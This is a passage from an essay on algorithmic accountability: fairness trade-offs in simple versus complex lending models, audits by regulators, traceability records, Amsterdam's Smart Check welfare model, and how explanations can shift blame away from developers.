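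Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple model can be improved in this way. There is always another model that is at least as accurate and at least as favourable to the disadvantaged group however many people the organisation accepts, and strictly better on both counts for at least one number of acceptances. This is because some cell always contains either disadvantaged people who are better than the cell's average or advantaged people who are worse. Moving some of the disadvantaged people up the ranking, or some of the advantaged people down, improves both measures.

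Their second theorem shows that simplifying a model can give its user a reason to discriminate. If the lender knew about savings, an applicant's group would not help it predict repayment, because people with savings repay equally often in both groups. Once the lender ignores savings, group membership helps predict who has them. Among applicants with steady jobs, about 89 percent of the advantaged group repay, compared with 85 percent of the disadvantaged group, so a lender that cares only about repayment now has a reason to prefer the advantaged group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to American laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. A large field experiment found that racial gaps in callbacks widened after such laws took effect, possibly because employers began using race to guess who had a record.

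The first theorem does not show that a black box would be fairer. The improved lending rule uses group membership to put one group's savers ahead of the other's, which the law may forbid when the group is a race or sex. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that the groups could also be defined by something like geographic disadvantage, which colleges often take into account. If the lender considered savings but ignored the group, it would lend first to all 65 savers. Borrowers would repay more of its loans than under the simple rule, but only 23 percent of the loans would go to the disadvantaged group, down from 30 percent. Adding detail to a model can therefore make it more accurate but less equal.

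The better rule can also be easy to understand: "disadvantaged applicants with savings first, then everyone else with a steady job". The theorem does not apply to every interpretable model. An additive model that uses all the inputs can give almost every applicant a separate score, so it need not lump people together in this way. Black boxes can lump people together too, since training programs often stop before making the finest distinctions to avoid fitting noise. Developers of interpretable models should check who loses when they drop an input or merge two categories.

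### When should a regulator audit instead?

A regulator concerned about unfair lending could require simple models, or allow any model and test the results. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) shows when each policy is better. In the paper's setup, the lender wants the most accurate predictions, while the regulator also has another goal, such as a smaller gap between racial groups. The regulator can understand only a linear formula with a few inputs. It can make the lender use such a formula as its model, or let the lender use a complicated model and set conditions on a linear summary of it.

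Under the second policy, the regulator controls only the part of the model that the summary captures, and the lender decides the rest. Suppose a company lets a manager use a complicated model to screen job applicants and sees only how the model treats a college degree. The manager can still penalise gaps in a CV. If women have more gaps, the model can disadvantage them even though its treatment of degrees looks fine.

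When the two sides want different predictions for the same people, auditing is better for the regulator if and only if:

min E[(f_L − f_R − βx)²] < min E[(f_R − βx)²]

Here f_L is the lender's ideal model, f_R is the regulator's, and βx is the best linear formula with a few inputs. The formula can differ between the two sides. The left side is the error that remains after summarising the disagreement between lender and regulator with such a formula, and the right side is the error that remains after summarising the regulator's ideal model. A regulator should therefore allow complicated models when the disagreement is easier to summarise this way than the regulator's ideal model is.

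For example, a home-equity loan may be a good sign about a borrower in a healthy economy and a bad one in a recession. Suppose a lender and a regulator disagree only about how to treat such loans. Their dispute involves one input, but predicting default accurately may take hundreds, so the regulator should allow a complex model and audit it. The regulator should instead insist on a simple model if a few facts predict default almost perfectly and the lender could use obscure combinations of hundreds of others to favour some customers.

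The choice of summary also matters. An ordinary explanation method picks the inputs that best describe the model's average behaviour. Blattner and colleagues show that the regulator does better with the inputs that best describe the disagreement. If the regulator wants to reduce a racial gap, these are the inputs that best predict a person's race, even if they do little to predict default.

They tested this on about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012, with 518 variables per person. An unregulated lender using boosted trees was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority ones. An ordinary summary reduced the gap to 0.9 points and a targeted one reduced it almost to zero, while the model still predicted default well. Restricting the lender to a simple model reduced the gap by only 1 point and made predictions considerably worse.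 Complex models subject to conditions also did better in a second test, where the regulator cared about defaults in a recession.

The comparison puts interpretable models at a disadvantage because the simple model was a linear regression with a few variables. An explainable boosting machine would probably have predicted better and could have met the same conditions. Blattner and colleagues acknowledge that combining the two policies could improve results, but doubt this would be realistic. Their theory assumes that the regulator knows how the data are distributed and what it and the lender disagree about.

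That last assumption matters most for accountability. A targeted audit finds the problem it targets, but the doctors who read the additive pneumonia model found errors that nobody had suspected. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reviews other limits of testing a model only from the outside. Auditors cannot study the model's components separately, a crude test can mislead them, and they may learn that the model breaks a rule without learning how to fix it. Still, Blattner and colleagues give a regulator with a specific worry good reason not to ban a complicated model that is clearly more accurate.

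### The cost of building a simple model

Small models can take longer to train than large ones. Billa and colleagues found that optimal sparse trees took about a hundred times as long to train as ordinary trees and predicted slightly less well.

Point scores are hard to find for a similar reason. If a program can give each of 20 facts any whole number of points from −10 to 10, there are 21^20 possible scores, or about 3 × 10²⁶. To find the best one, the program has to rule out most of them without trying each. Rudin reports that newer programs can do this within minutes for a moderate number of inputs, and that CORELS found its three rules in under a minute.

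These costs are small for a bank or a court system, and black boxes also require computing resources. In the *Light-Weight Benchmarks* tests, foundation models needed between 0.8 and more than 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, while boosted trees needed none.

Experts' time probably costs more. Someone who knows the field has to decide which inputs are meaningful and what would make a model understandable to its users. One of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months trying to build a point score by hand, adding and removing variables and rounding the weights, before a program helped. Many organisations have no analysts with the right training. Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions, a flawed model costs more than the extra work.

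Rudin may be right about society as a whole, but the developer pays for the work and other people benefit from it. As she points out, a prisoner may spend extra years in prison because of a typing error in a complicated score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. Such a developer has little reason to pay for a more readable model unless a customer or regulator insists.

### The cost of publishing a model

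A developer can build a readable model and keep it secret, as with COMPAS. The developer then avoids most of the remaining drawbacks, which come from disclosure, but outsiders cannot read the model.

Disclosing a model can destroy the business that sells it. A company could not keep charging courts for each prediction if the courts could apply three published rules for free. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for a model and then releasing it to the public, which she thinks would appeal to universities and charities. She concedes that too broad a rule against black boxes could drive companies away from work that benefits society. De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, notes that some software companies do well while publishing their code, but that few others accept this as a way to innovate.

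A simple model has a commercial cost even if the company keeps it secret, because a competitor may be able to reconstruct a model with only a few inputs by comparing enough applicants' data with their scores. Rudin points out that this gives companies a reason to make their models more complicated than they need to be.

People may also change their behaviour once they know the rules. De Laat imagines tax evaders who stop making large charitable donations because they learn that these attract inspections, and borrowers who give up their credit cards because they learn that using them counts against them. The evaders are no more honest and the borrowers no more creditworthy than before, so the model becomes less accurate. He contrasts this with published hotel rankings, where a hotel that cleans its rooms to earn a better rating does become a better hotel.

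Rudin thinks that a model people can game was probably badly designed, and that people should have to become better borrowers to improve their credit scores. That standard is fair for some inputs, such as debt in the lender's point score, because an applicant who pays off debt to gain a point has also reduced her risk. It is harder to meet when the developer is looking for people who want to hide. Many useful clues to tax fraud are not themselves fraudulent, so people can change them and keep committing fraud. Secrecy is therefore easier to justify in a fraud investigation than in a loan application. Even with a black box, though, any explanation that shows people how to get a different result weakens that secrecy, because it also reveals something about how to game the model.

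Privacy is mainly a problem when a developer publishes the training data, which may contain sensitive records about thousands of people. A point score contains none of these records, so a developer can publish the formula and still protect past borrowers. The exception is a model that compares each applicant with the most similar past cases, because those cases are other people's files. Billa and colleagues count this method as interpretable because people can look up the cases behind a prediction.

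De Laat also worries about stigma. If an agency publishes a model that treats a race or religion as a sign of risk, members of that group may feel singled out, and other people may conclude that something is wrong with them. Hiding the model would prevent some of this harm, but the agency would go on treating the group as suspect without having to defend doing so in public.

Because of these drawbacks, de Laat concludes that, for the time being, developers should normally disclose everything only to oversight bodies, which would keep it confidential. People affected by a decision would get an explanation of their own case. He also wants developers to prefer understandable models, even if they are somewhat less accurate. His compromise suits tax inspections and protects trade secrets, but it makes rules harder for people to challenge than if they were published. Because SCHUFA's criteria were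 public, the man could ask what his flat had to do with his finances without relying on an oversight body.

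## What must be recorded to trace a decision to its developers?

The man who complained to vzbv could see that his flat affected his SCHUFA score. To judge whether it should, he would have needed to know who had proposed that criterion, what evidence they had for it and which alternatives they had considered. A published formula contains none of this, so somebody has to record it during development, in a form that links each choice to the decisions that follow from it.

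Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) defines a traceable system as one whose records help people understand why it behaves as it does, including how its developers created it, for what purpose and through what decisions. Kroll collected requirements from AI principles and policy documents around the world, matched them with the available tools, and found that the tools did not yet cover everything traceability requires. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a practical test of whether someone can reconstruct the files, settings and decisions that produced a system's behaviour at a given time, and link them to the people responsible.

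### What the formula leaves out

An applicant can check the sum of her points under the imaginary lender's system, but she cannot tell from the score who decided to predict default, whose records the points came from, or why refusals start at 3.

The cut-off depends on the lender's aims as well as on the data. Suppose the lender earns G on a loan that a borrower repays and loses C on a default. If p is the probability of default, lending is profitable on average when:

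p < G / (G + C)

If G is £500 and C is £4,500, the limit is 10 percent. If the lender recovers more of the money, so that a default costs only £2,000, the limit rises to 20 percent. If borrowers with 3 points default 15 percent of the time, the lender should refuse them when a default costs £4,500 and lend to them when it costs £2,000. It might also have set the cut-off for another reason, such as limiting complaints. The applicant sees the same 3 in the formula whatever the reason.

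The developer also chooses what to predict. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, point out that a lender that wants to maximise profit may predict the profit from each applicant, while a more cautious lender may predict default. A lender that wants to reach people whom others overlook may also predict default, but look for different data about them. How the lender uses the prediction matters too. One lender might automatically refuse everyone with a predicted default risk above 50 percent, while a credit union might ask a loan officer to review everyone between 40 and 60 percent. A predatory lender could even use the same model's predictions to find people who would accept an excessive interest rate, and nobody could discover this by reading the model.

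*The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) lists questions that a forum should ask about a design. Who set the requirements, and how? Which alternatives did the developers consider, and why did they reject them? Would the harm have happened under all of the alternatives or only some? How do the developers know that the system meets its requirements in practice? The question about harm helps assign blame. In an earlier example, the lender had discarded an equally accurate rule under which the applicant would have received her loan. If every reasonable rule would have refused her, the refusal is mostly due to her record, but the lender has more to justify if only the chosen rule would have.

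Kroll also describes tools that can help answer these questions, including design documents, technical specifications, software tests, impact assessments, audits and assurance cases, which are documents meant to convince a sceptical expert that a system works as intended. For the point score, a design document could record why the developer set the debt threshold at 40 percent. A software test could confirm that an applicant with debt of 41 percent gets the extra point, and an audit could check whether people above the threshold default more often. A lender with only the software test could show that its program follows the rule, but not that the rule is a good one.

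### Understanding a rule without accepting it

Selbst and Barocas distinguish two complaints that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can follow them. It is nonintuitive if people can follow a rule but cannot think of a sensible reason for it. To illustrate nonintuitive rules, they quote the law professor Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast, and police predicting trouble in a park from people's hairstyles.

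An interpretable model lets people see its rule and use their intuition to decide whether it is acceptable. This worked for the doctors who saw that asthma should not protect people from dying of pneumonia. But intuition can mislead people into accepting a false pattern that fits their beliefs or rejecting a real one that does not. Selbst and Barocas argue that intuition is least useful where machine learning is most valuable, in finding patterns that nobody expected. They doubt that requiring models to rely on causes instead of correlations would help, since the causes of human behaviour can be just as strange.

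One proposal is to look at how the developers arrived at the rule. A forum would need to know what values and constraints shaped the project, how these affected the model, and how staff use its output. The developer could provide this in an impact statement, modelled on those that American agencies write for projects that affect the environment. It would describe the options it considered, including doing nothing, give its reasons and predict the effects of each. The public could comment on a draft before the final version. Alternatively, the developer could keep its records private until a lawsuit or an audit forces it to hand them over.

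A careful process can still produce a bad rule. Even if SCHUFA had excellent records of how it came to consider people's addresses, the man with the flat might still object, but he could dispute the agency's actual reason instead of guessing at it. Selbst and Barocas say only that evidence of care and thought can sometimes justify a model.

### Twelve steps that need records

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) sets out which records to keep, starting from English administrative law. Under that law, judges usually examine how officials reached a decision rather than whether it was right. Officials must consider relevant information, ignore irrelevant information, get the facts right and avoid even the appearance of bias. A judge who doesn't understand the model can still check much of this by examining the inputs the developer selected, the training data, the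 data about the person and the outputs that staff relied on.

Cobbe and colleagues call a process reviewable if an organisation records enough of it for this kind of examination. They divide the process into four stages with twelve steps.

*Commissioning* consists of defining the problem, assessing the likely impact and buying whatever the organisation will not build itself. The records include board minutes, consultants' reports, risk assessments, tender documents and contracts. Contracts matter because a deployer may otherwise be unable to get information from its supplier. In Australia, a person who asked how a system had calculated rental subsidies could not find out, because an outside company owned the system and the law protected the company's intellectual property.

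*Model building* consists of collecting data, preparing it, training the model and testing it. Developers should record where the data came from, how they filled in missing values, which methods they tried and discarded, and what settings they used. They should also record any stand-ins for things they could not measure directly, such as a grade average for a student's success. Managers should document their approval of these choices. Without a record of approval, an investigator might find the programmer who entered a threshold but not the executive who wanted it.

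*Decision-making* covers deployment, use and consequences. An organisation needs to keep its manuals and training materials. For each decision, it also needs to log the inputs, outputs and model version, what staff saw on their screens, and what happened afterwards to the person affected. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what staff actually do, because this often differs from what the manual requires.

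*Investigation* consists of audits and disclosure. The organisation should record what auditors examined and found, what it changed as a result, and what information it released and to whom.

With such records, an investigator could work backwards from the decision to refuse the applicant a loan. The log would show her data and the version of the score used. The version number would lead to the training data and settings, and then to the document in which a manager approved the cut-off and gave reasons for it. If the log omits the version number, the investigator may get no further, however thorough the other documents are.

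Keeping everything would also cause problems. Records about people can leak or attract police interest, and a forum may not find what it needs among millions of log entries. Incomplete records can lead a forum to blame the wrong step. Cobbe and colleagues therefore recommend keeping records that are relevant to the particular forum, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. They also accept that even good records may not reveal an organisation's business model or its power over the people it judges.

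### How much would the records cost?

Hauer and colleagues estimate the cost of opening each of their eight phases of development and use to scrutiny. They distinguish publishing information from giving outsiders access to the data or the system. They list 15 kinds of information to publish and rate the cost of publishing each as low.

| Phase | Information to publish |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Intended uses; requirements documents; overall goal |
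| Data collection | How, when and what data the collectors gathered; how they made vague concepts measurable |
| Training data | How people labelled the cases; choice of variables; cleaning methods; summary statistics |
| Choice of method | Method, software and settings |
| Training | Details such as the split between training and test data |
| Testing | Results on all measures of quality |
| Use | Rules for staff, including how to overrule the system and handle objections |
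| Evaluation in use | How the operator judges success; the results |

Access costs more. Hauer and colleagues rate full access to the data as medium-cost. They rate it as high-cost to let outsiders run the system on inputs of their choice or examine its outputs in real use. All three kinds of access require protecting personal data and trade secrets, and outsiders may learn how to game the system.

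These are rough estimates, and they leave out the work of producing the information. Publishing test results is cheap, for example, but the developer must first pay for the tests. Hauer and colleagues also note that if nobody documented how a dataset was collected, it is often impossible to reconstruct this later, so the low rating applies to developers who kept notes at the time. They warn that requirements documents can be expensive to publish if trade secrets must be removed first.

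Publishing an overall goal can cause trouble for an organisation because people may object to it. In Austria, the operator of a system that predicted jobseekers' chances of finding work had to defend it in public after activists and researchers called it discriminatory. The operator may have found this unwelcome, but accountability requires a forum to question an organisation about its conduct, as happened here.

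With the cheap mechanisms, the forum mostly has to take the developer's word. Hauer and colleagues consider being able to run the system on chosen inputs the most valuable mechanism for judging whether it is suitable, but this is also among the most expensive. A regulator could reasonably require all 15 disclosures from any developer of high-stakes systems and test the systems whose disclosures raise doubts. It should also test some systems at random, because a developer with something to hide might publish disclosures that raise no doubts.

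### Why the links break

Programmers' tools automatically save every version of the code, which should make software easier to trace than most products. But *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) notes that software teams record changes in their goals informally at best. They carefully trace each requirement to the code that carries it out only in highly regulated areas, such as medical devices and flight control. A lender may therefore know exactly when a programmer changed the debt threshold from 45 to 40 percent but not why.

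Traceability records are tedious to keep and easily fall out of date. *ReqToCode* (2026) cites a study of 55 practitioners, who generally saw traceability as expensive manual work that rapid changes to the software kept undoing. Teams often keep a table that links requirements to pieces of code, but a programmer can delete the code without any warning that the table is now wrong. Kroll adds that fast, iterative development leaves fewer points at which anyone reviews and approves the result.

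Even automatic records may not identify which system was tested. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) describes a software team that released an AI system after it passed an evaluation. The field for the system's identity was empty in all fourteen evaluation records. The only surviving identifier referred to a server slot and was the same for two different releases.

The usual way to prevent this is a digital fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, the fingerprint changes, even if a label such as "version 3" stays the same. Azarang examined the public documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to release software or run AI models. Azarang found none that by default produced a fingerprint covering everything that determines an AI system's behaviour, including the model version, instructions, tools and settings.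 Sixteen of the 27 platforms for AI models and agents gave each configuration a fixed version number, but users referred to it through labels that someone could later reassign to a different version.

This survey covered what platforms record by default, so a developer could still add the missing fingerprint. Azarang also notes that an ordinary fingerprint of the source code is enough when nothing else can change independently. This would apply to a point score written directly into a lender's program. A simple model is therefore easier to trace in this respect, as long as the lender also records why it chose the points.

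A decision is also harder to trace when it passes between organisations. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) discusses research on decision provenance, which means following data into a decision and on to its effects, across companies as well as programs. It says researchers have described what platforms should make traceable, but have not mapped where tracing fails in the recommendation system of a very large platform. In OQ's case, the bank had the score and SCHUFA had the details behind it, so perfect records at either company would not have helped her unless someone could connect them.

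### Are records better than explanations?

Kroll argues that forums should care more about records and verification than about explanations of individual outputs. He thinks a system is not inscrutable merely because nobody can follow its calculations, since a forum can still demand to know what its developers built it for and why they thought it suitable. If they had no grounds for thinking so, Kroll would call their use of the system malpractice. He therefore attributes inscrutability to the power of the organisations that control a system, not to its complexity.

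One of Kroll's examples is a credit model that learns to predict repayment from how well people dress. A truthful explanation could show an applicant that her clothes counted against her, and the model might predict accurately for a while. But good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and people could borrow a suit to get a loan. A developer that checked whether the model measured creditworthiness would reject it. He adds that explaining single decisions can't show whether a system treats groups fairly. Wrong outputs come with explanations too, and people may believe them because they tend to trust machines.

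Kroll's argument applies to both interpretable models and post-hoc explanations, since a formula that gives points for clothes is no better for being readable. But the argument relies on forums getting the records and using them. He acknowledges that people who need to review a design usually cannot see the documents, and that authorities sometimes fail to act on the evidence they have.

Azarang proposes a stricter standard called justifiability, under which an organisation must not release a system unless the evidence available at the time supports doing so. A developer can satisfy ordinary traceability by keeping perfect records of its decision to release a bad model. Under Azarang's proposal, a program would check before each release that the software, settings and other components match those the developer tested, and that the test results come from that version. It would also check that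 someone with the authority to do so approved that version, and that the approval and the evidence came in the right order. If a lender tested its score on Monday, changed the cut-off on Tuesday and tried to release it on Wednesday using Monday's results, the program would block the release.

These checks can stop a mistake before it affects anyone, whereas an audit trail mostly helps afterwards. But they are purely formal, and Azarang accepts that the program cannot tell whether the manager thought about the evidence or just clicked "approve". A lender could pass every check with a model that predicts the wrong thing, so someone still has to judge the choices that Selbst and Barocas want developers to document.

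A person who has been refused a loan may care less about records than about why she was refused and what she can do about it. Selbst and Barocas consider two such reasons for giving people explanations, respecting their dignity and helping them to act, and conclude that neither fully answers the concerns about automated decisions. Even if they are right, records do not replace explanations for these purposes. If the lender has her income wrong, a complete audit trail will still contain the wrong figure. She may be the only person who can spot the error, and an explanation can give her a reason to check for it.

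Cobbe and colleagues object that explanations put the burden of challenging a system on the people it is used to make decisions about, who often have little choice about dealing with it. They also point out that English administrative law imposes no general duty to give reasons, although failing to give them for an important decision can be unlawful. Their objection is a good argument against making individuals do a regulator's job, but it is compatible with telling people enough to contest their own cases. Kroll agrees that explanations and design records can support each other.

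### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to do most of what these writers recommend. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city developed a model called Smart Check to flag welfare applications for further investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a higher share of its investigations, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers.

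The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up readable curves, with 15 features. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, which the city wrote for a public list of Dutch government algorithms, says the features drew on information about applicants' homes, income, assets and earlier benefits. None of them explicitly stated a person's gender or ethnic background, though the developers knew that some might correlate with these traits. The model gave each application a score, and the city sent those above 0.56 for investigation.

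The developers trained the model on past investigations, in which staff had labelled applications as worth investigating or not. The city admitted that these labels were open to interpretation, and the model could learn any prejudice behind them. The training data was also unrepresentative, because more than half of its cases were labelled "worth investigating", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people.

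This affects what a score of 0.56 means. Suppose half of the training cases were worth investigating, but only 7 percent of real applications are, and the two sets of cases are otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or about 1.27 to 1, in the training data. Among real applicants, the odds would be 1.27 × 0.07 / 0.93, or about 0.1 to 1, which is a probability of roughly 9 percent. The true figure may have been different, because caseworkers probably missed some cases and flagged others wrongly. Either way, nobody could tell from the formula and the threshold alone whether a score of 0.56 meant that a problem was likely or unlikely.

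To test the first version, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then investigated the cases it had flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports used counts of right and wrong predictions to compare Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in four ways:

| Measure for the original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
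| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30 percent worse off by that measure, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports found the model more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

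The city then changed how much each training case counted. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and it did the opposite among the other cases. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of people in both groups.

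The improvement widened other gaps. Lighthouse Reports points out that when groups differ in how many people are worth investigating, reducing one kind of bias makes another worse. The table shows how this can happen. If the city had cut the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged from 17.7 to 13.7 percent and kept all the correct flags, about 28 percent of the flags on non-Dutch applicants would have been wrong, compared with 39.6 percent for Dutch applicants. That gap would have grown from 6 points to 12. The actual reweighting also widened the gap between full-time parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people without children. The city had tried to correct only biases about nationality.

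In summer 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on all new applications, this time with real consequences. The bias reversed, so that Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22 percent more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. Lighthouse Reports suspects the threshold was too low, which the city could easily have fixed, but Lighthouse could not explain why the bias had reversed. In late November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the project.

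### What could outsiders find out?

Lighthouse Reports asked for documents, code and data in January 2023, while the city was still developing the model, and the city complied immediately. In other investigations, the journalists had fought for more than a year to get similar material. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual cases, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. These covered eight ways of grouping applicants, across the training, test, trial-run and 2023 pilot data. This took a lot of time, and the journalists had to trust the city's figures, although they saw no sign that anyone had altered them.

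The city's published account shows which features the model used, where the threshold lay, which definition of fairness the city chose and why, and how the reweighting affected other groups. Critics could dispute the city's choice using the city's own reasons and numbers. The account attributes these choices to the city as a whole, so readers can hold the organisation answerable but do not learn which official approved the threshold.

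Most of this came from records and outcome counts, which the city could also have supplied for a black box. The list of features was, if anything, falsely reassuring, because it omitted nationality and gender, yet the model was still biased. The readable model was more useful for individual cases, since the city says staff could see which data had led to a flag. That would have mattered to someone wrongly flagged in the pilot, who faced a real investigation while the city was still finding out that the model did not work.

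The case supports Kroll's view that verification matters more than explanation for judging a whole system. The city set the model's goals in advance, measured whether it met them, and stopped when it did not. Rotterdam, which also used an algorithm to score welfare recipients, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Because those test results did not exist, no disclosure order could have produced them.

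When Amsterdam repeated parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not reconstruct from its records how it had divided the data into training and test cases. Its figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall conclusions were the same. Without the original division, an outsider cannot confirm that the developers tested the model only on cases outside its training data, or work out why the figures differ. The finding that the bias reversed in the pilot is more reliable, because the city measured it on new applications.

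The developers could easily have prevented this by saving a list of the case numbers in each group, or the starting value of the random number generator that divided them. Hauer and colleagues rate the disclosure of such training details as low-cost, and Kroll considers it malpractice to build a system whose results should be reproducible but are not. Azarang's conditions would also have required the city to tie its bias report to the exact model it released. Even then, the city would not have predicted the reversal, which only the pilot revealed.

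The public register is less informative than the journalists' account. The city last changed its Smart Check entry in September 2025, almost two years after it shelved the model. The entry lists the status as "out of use" and the end date as September 2023, but still describes the pilot as in progress. The city still says there that the model treats groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and judges applications better than staff can. A welfare applicant who read the entry would learn that the city had stopped using Smart Check, but not that the bias had reversed.

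## Do explanations shift blame away from developers?

Lima and colleagues argued in 2022 that post-hoc explanations can encourage people to blame the machine or the decision subject instead of the developer. Supporters of explainable systems hope that explanations will instead lead people to the humans who are responsible. Someone whom Amsterdam's Smart Check wrongly flagged in the 2023 pilot, for example, could have blamed the city, the investigator who came to her home, the model, or herself for something in her application.

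### Why there might be nobody to blame

Their argument starts from an older worry, the responsibility gap. Matthias began the debate about it in 2004 with *The responsibility gap*. He assumes that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. When the manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies in the operating manual what it will do, control passes to the operator, who can predict the results and is responsible for them. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible for the defect.

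Machines that keep learning after they are sold disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control over the delay to be responsible for it.

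Many scoring systems don't fit this description well. A lender that trains a score once and then leaves it unchanged can test it before using it on anyone. Matthias also concedes that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a product without proper warnings. Similarly, a developer can be at fault for releasing a poorly tested model even if it could not have foreseen a particular refusal. Matthias contrasts neural networks with older systems that store their knowledge as explicit rules, which people can inspect and correct. By his reasoning, the gap should be narrower for interpretable models, and a developer that picks a black box when an interpretable model would do has chosen to give up some control.

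Lima and colleagues judge whether humans are still in charge of a system using a test from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who call the goal "meaningful human control". The test has two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. A credit model that rewards good clothes fails this condition if the lender wants to lend to people who will repay. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to realise that others may hold them responsible for its effects. The model can fail this condition if its programmers know its limits but assume the bank will take responsibility, while the bank's managers accept responsibility but overestimate the model.

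### How an explanation could redirect blame

The 2022 argument starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that to blame people is to respond to the reasons on which they acted. Someone who asks why an algorithm refused her a loan expects to hear reasons. If a program supplies something that sounds like a reason, it starts to look like an agent that had reasons and can be criticised for them. An explanation may also make the system seem more deliberate or more capable. People blame one another more for harm they caused intentionally or could have prevented, so they may also blame such a system more.

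The second step concerns the decision subject. Suppose the imaginary lender tells its applicant that she would have got the loan with less debt. She now appears to understand the system and know how to change its decision, so an observer may think she meets the tracing condition and shares responsibility for the refusal. Lima and colleagues consider this mistaken. She has learned about one alternative and had no say in the rule. Some explanations do not even describe anything a person can do, such as telling someone with no assets that she lacked collateral.

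In the third step, the developer takes advantage of both impressions. The developer controls what the explanation contains, so it can present a refusal as the algorithm's decision or draw attention to what the applicant could have done differently. It can also offer explanations voluntarily, as a sign of good conduct that makes regulation seem unnecessary.

Lima and colleagues did not test any of these steps. For the first step, they cited experiments showing that people blame machines for harm, including one in which people blamed an algorithm that made bail decisions about as much as a human judge. Those experiments concern machines in general, and Lima and colleagues inferred the extra effect of explanations from theories about how humans blame each other. For the second step, they cited studies in which people misunderstood or misused explanations, but misunderstanding an explanation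 is different from being blamed for the decision. The third step shows that developers have an opportunity and a motive, but not how often they act on them.

### Agency laundering

Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, give a more exact account of how organisations hide behind technology. On their definition, an organisation launders its agency when five things are true:

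1. It is morally responsible for some matter.
2. It gives a technology, process or other party a causal role in that matter.
3. It presents that party or technology as having qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. It thereby obscures how much it contributed to the result itself.
5. As a result, it fails to account adequately for what happened.

Their simplest example involves no computers. The head of a university department wants to abolish a subject, so she gives the decision to a committee that she knows will abolish it. When colleagues complain, she replies that the committee decided. She would not have laundered her agency if she had set up the same committee because she believed in democratic decisions, even if she had known how it would vote. She would then have had to justify only her decision to hand over the question.

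From 2012, the school district in Houston, Texas, used a commercial system called EVAAS to help decide which teachers to dismiss. EVAAS estimates teachers' effectiveness from their students' test results. In the first three years, the district removed 20 to 25 percent of the teachers rated ineffective. Teachers could not check their scores because the method was proprietary. The district said it would not correct individual errors because that would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change other teachers' scores. The teachers sued, and a federal court agreed that the district had violated their right to due process.

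The district defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of students' progress. Rubel and colleagues reply that even if it is, students' progress is different from a teacher's contribution to it, so the district had not justified the dismissals. An explanation can launder agency in the same way. A lender could accurately report which facts lowered an applicant's score without saying why it considers them a good reason to refuse a loan.

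Laundering may also happen by accident. *The Algorithm Decides* (Johnston, 2023) argues that well-meant simplified explanations can transfer an organisation's responsibility to something that is not an agent, which makes it harder for people to seek redress. A company can also use the responsibility gap itself as an excuse. Rubel and colleagues imagine a company that sells a learning robot toy without fully testing whether it could knock over a small child. If the company later claims that it could not have foreseen an injury because the learning process was opaque, it draws attention away from its decision to sell the toy.

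### Do people blame a machine more when it explains itself?

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) tested how explanations affect blame in three experiments with 1,153 people in total. Each participant read a short story and rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame the AI system, its developer and the organisation using it each deserved.

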